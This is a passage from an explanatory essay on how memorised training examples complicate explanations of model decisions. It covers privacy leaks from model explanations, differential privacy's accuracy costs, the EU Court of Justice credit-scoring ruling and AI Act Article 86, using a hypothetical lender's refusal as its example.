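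When a model's answer rests on an image's resemblance to a memorised record, that resemblance still depends on the rest of the training data, from which the model learned which images to treat as similar. The record is therefore specific to this answer but only part of its cause. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorised rare examples can also help a model with new combinations of rare features. An accurate explanation of such an answer might have to cite an example for each feature.

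Feldman's argument is about how a model achieves the best average accuracy, so it doesn't show that any particular answer rests on a single record. His definition of memorisation doesn't show this either, because it measures how a training example affects the model's answer for that same example. To attribute the answer for a new photograph to an old one, an investigator would have to show that removing the old photograph from the training data changes that answer.

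### Disclosing someone else's data

Even when an investigator can identify the memorised record behind a decision, naming it may reveal private information about another person, such as a patient's scan or a customer's payment history.

*On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (Shokri, Strobel and Zick, 2019) was the first extensive study of whether someone who can query a model and receive explanations could find out whose data it was trained on. If a model was trained only on patients with a certain disease, for instance, learning that a person's record was in the training data would reveal their diagnosis.

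Even explanations that only score the input's features, as a heat map does, leaked some information about which examples the model trained on. Gradient-based scores tended to vary more across features when the model was uncertain, and models are usually less certain about examples they did not train on. Methods that average over many altered inputs leaked less, but Shokri and colleagues think their explanations may also be less accurate as a result.

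Explanations that name influential training records leaked far more, since they reveal the records directly. The record named as influential for a training example was often the example itself. On some datasets, the researchers could recover almost the entire training set from a series of such explanations. Unusual records had the most influence, so the data of minorities was at particular risk. Feldman argues that a model most needs to memorise the records of people who resemble few others in the data, but faithful explanations would also expose these people most often.

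A later review, *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026), covered 25 studies of attacks that use explanations. It found no type of explanation that is always unsafe and no defence that always works. Some attacks worked well on one dataset and hardly better than guessing on another. Several studies also overstate the danger of explanations because they improve other parts of the attack too. In one case, a version of the attack without any explanation also did much better than older methods. A fair test compares the attacker with one who has everything except the explanation.

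Oksuz and colleagues also point out that calculating a record's influence on its own prediction normally requires access to the model and its training data. An outsider would therefore depend on the operator to release this information. An operator that never names training records avoids the most direct leak, but also withholds the explanation that would be accurate for a memorised answer.

A developer could instead limit memorisation during training by using differential privacy, which restricts how much any single record can affect the trained model. With a strict enough limit, the model cannot memorise individual labels, so no answer should rest on one person's record. However, this lowers accuracy. Feldman cites a 2017 study in which models trained this way got 98% of handwritten digits right instead of 99.2%, and 82.7% of photographed house numbers instead of 92.8%. Methods may have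 improved since then, but his theory predicts that some loss will remain and that it will disproportionately affect less common groups. The limit that protects a person with an unusual record also reduces what the model learns from that record, which makes the model worse for people like them.

### The EU ruling on automated credit decisions

Privacy limits what a company may disclose, but the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The right covers decisions that use personal data, rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. According to AlgoSoc's *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024), a 2023 ruling extended the right to cover an automated score that largely determines a decision someone else makes.

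In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on what such an explanation must achieve, in case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by the agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. CK wanted to know what had happened. The legal commentary *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) notes that her credit score was in fact good.

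According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the ruling, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), CK was entitled to an explanation of how the decision about her was made, and the explanation must enable her to understand and challenge it. The company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to produce her credit profile, but it need not disclose the algorithm, according to cdbf.ch's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*. It also cannot use trade secrecy to withhold information from the authority or court handling the case, which must weigh the competing interests.

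### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act contains a separate right to an explanation. The current text, in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of a high-risk AI system in most of the areas listed in the Act's Annex III, such as employment, education and essential services. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and they consider those effects harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the organisation for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken".

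Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide this right. For a fully automated credit refusal, the GDPR would normally apply instead. AlgoSoc expects Article 86 to matter more where a person makes the decision with advice from an AI system, or where the system uses no personal data. AlgoSoc also warns that companies may argue that a system in a listed area is not high-risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task.

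On a plain reading, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, the AI Act's general date of application. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the first three sections of Chapter III, which define high-risk systems and set most of the duties for them, to 2 December 2027 for systems in the Annex III areas. It did not postpone Article 86, which is in Chapter IX.

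The practical effect of Article 86 before December 2027 is less clear. The right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not yet apply. The amended Act also generally exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before the postponed date until someone significantly changes their design. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030. A company could argue that either provision releases it from Article 86 for now. Someone refused a job could reply that Annex III already lists the relevant uses and that the legislators chose not to postpone the right.

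### What a memorising model would have to explain

Neither the ruling nor Article 86 deals with memorised training examples, so we can only infer how they apply to a model that relies on them. For example, a lender's model might have memorised the record of one earlier customer, a freelance translator who moved house three times in a year and did not repay a loan. That record could then lead the lender to refuse a new applicant with a very similar history.

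The lender could say that its system compares applicants' details with those of earlier customers. This is true of everyone who applies, and it gives the applicant nothing specific to dispute. It would probably not meet the Court's standard.

The lender could instead cite the applicant's irregular income and frequent moves. This sounds like the kind of reason the law expects, and a feature-based explanation may even highlight it. But if the model accepts other applicants with both traits and refuses only those who match the translator in nearly every detail, the lender isn't applying the principle it has stated. The applicant might spend a year at one address to improve their chances, and the next application might succeed only because it no longer matched the old record. Like the beagle's collar, the address would have affected the decision without being a good reason for it.

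The accurate explanation is that the application closely resembled one from an earlier customer who did not repay. The lender could say this without naming the translator, though a detailed enough description might still identify them. The applicant could then argue that one customer's default is weak evidence that another will default. The applicant could not check whether the record was correct, but a court or data protection authority might be able to. Article 86 seems to require less. A lender might cover the "main elements" of a decision by describing the score and how its staff used it, without tracing the score to any training record.

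This suggests that an explanation can satisfy the wording of EU law while misdescribing how the model works, and that an accurate explanation may leave the lender with a decision that is hard to defend. It does not mean that EU law forbids lenders to use models that memorise.

### Explanation by similar cases

People often explain decisions by citing similar cases. An estate agent values a house by what comparable houses nearby have sold for, and a court may follow an earlier judgment. People accept these explanations even though they cite cases instead of a formula. If a model works in the same way, naming the earlier case is a legitimate explanation of its decision.

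Citing a memorised example is a correct explanation of a decision in some circumstances. The first requirement is that the decision depended on that example. This is true by design for a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the most similar training example. For a neural network, a similar-looking training example may have had no effect on the decision. Influence scores can suggest candidates but are not reliable enough to confirm that the decision depended on them, so the surest check is still to remove the example and retrain.

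An example that passes this check explains where the answer came from but may not justify it. If the mislabelled beagle led the model to call another photograph of the same dog a teapot, citing the first photograph would be accurate but would not justify the answer. An earlier example justifies an answer only if its label is correct and the two cases are alike in ways that bear on that label. For two scans, the shape of the tumour is a relevant similarity, but the hospital's stamp is not. The estate agent's client can check such things by looking at the other house. Someone who receives a model's decision also needs a way to check the earlier case, which is easy to provide if it is a published photograph but difficult if it is a stranger's medical file.

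How much a single case can justify also depends on how consistent the labels are. Feldman's model assumes that all examples of the same kind have the same true label. This is reasonable for animals, where one correctly labelled photograph of a rare bird is a good reason to label the next bird of that species the same way. It is a poor assumption for loans, because people with nearly identical histories behave differently. Suppose 5% of applicants with the translator's profile would fail to repay. If the only customer with that profile in the training data defaulted, a model that memorised this outcome would refuse everyone with the profile, although 95% would repay. Feldman's argument does not support memorising here, because it applies only when the observed label is the most likely one.

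A lender with 400 earlier customers of this kind could report how many of them had repaid. That would give the applicant a better reason and reveal much less about any one customer, and the model would not need to memorise anyone. A lender with only one such customer can accurately say where the decision came from, but can give little reason for it.
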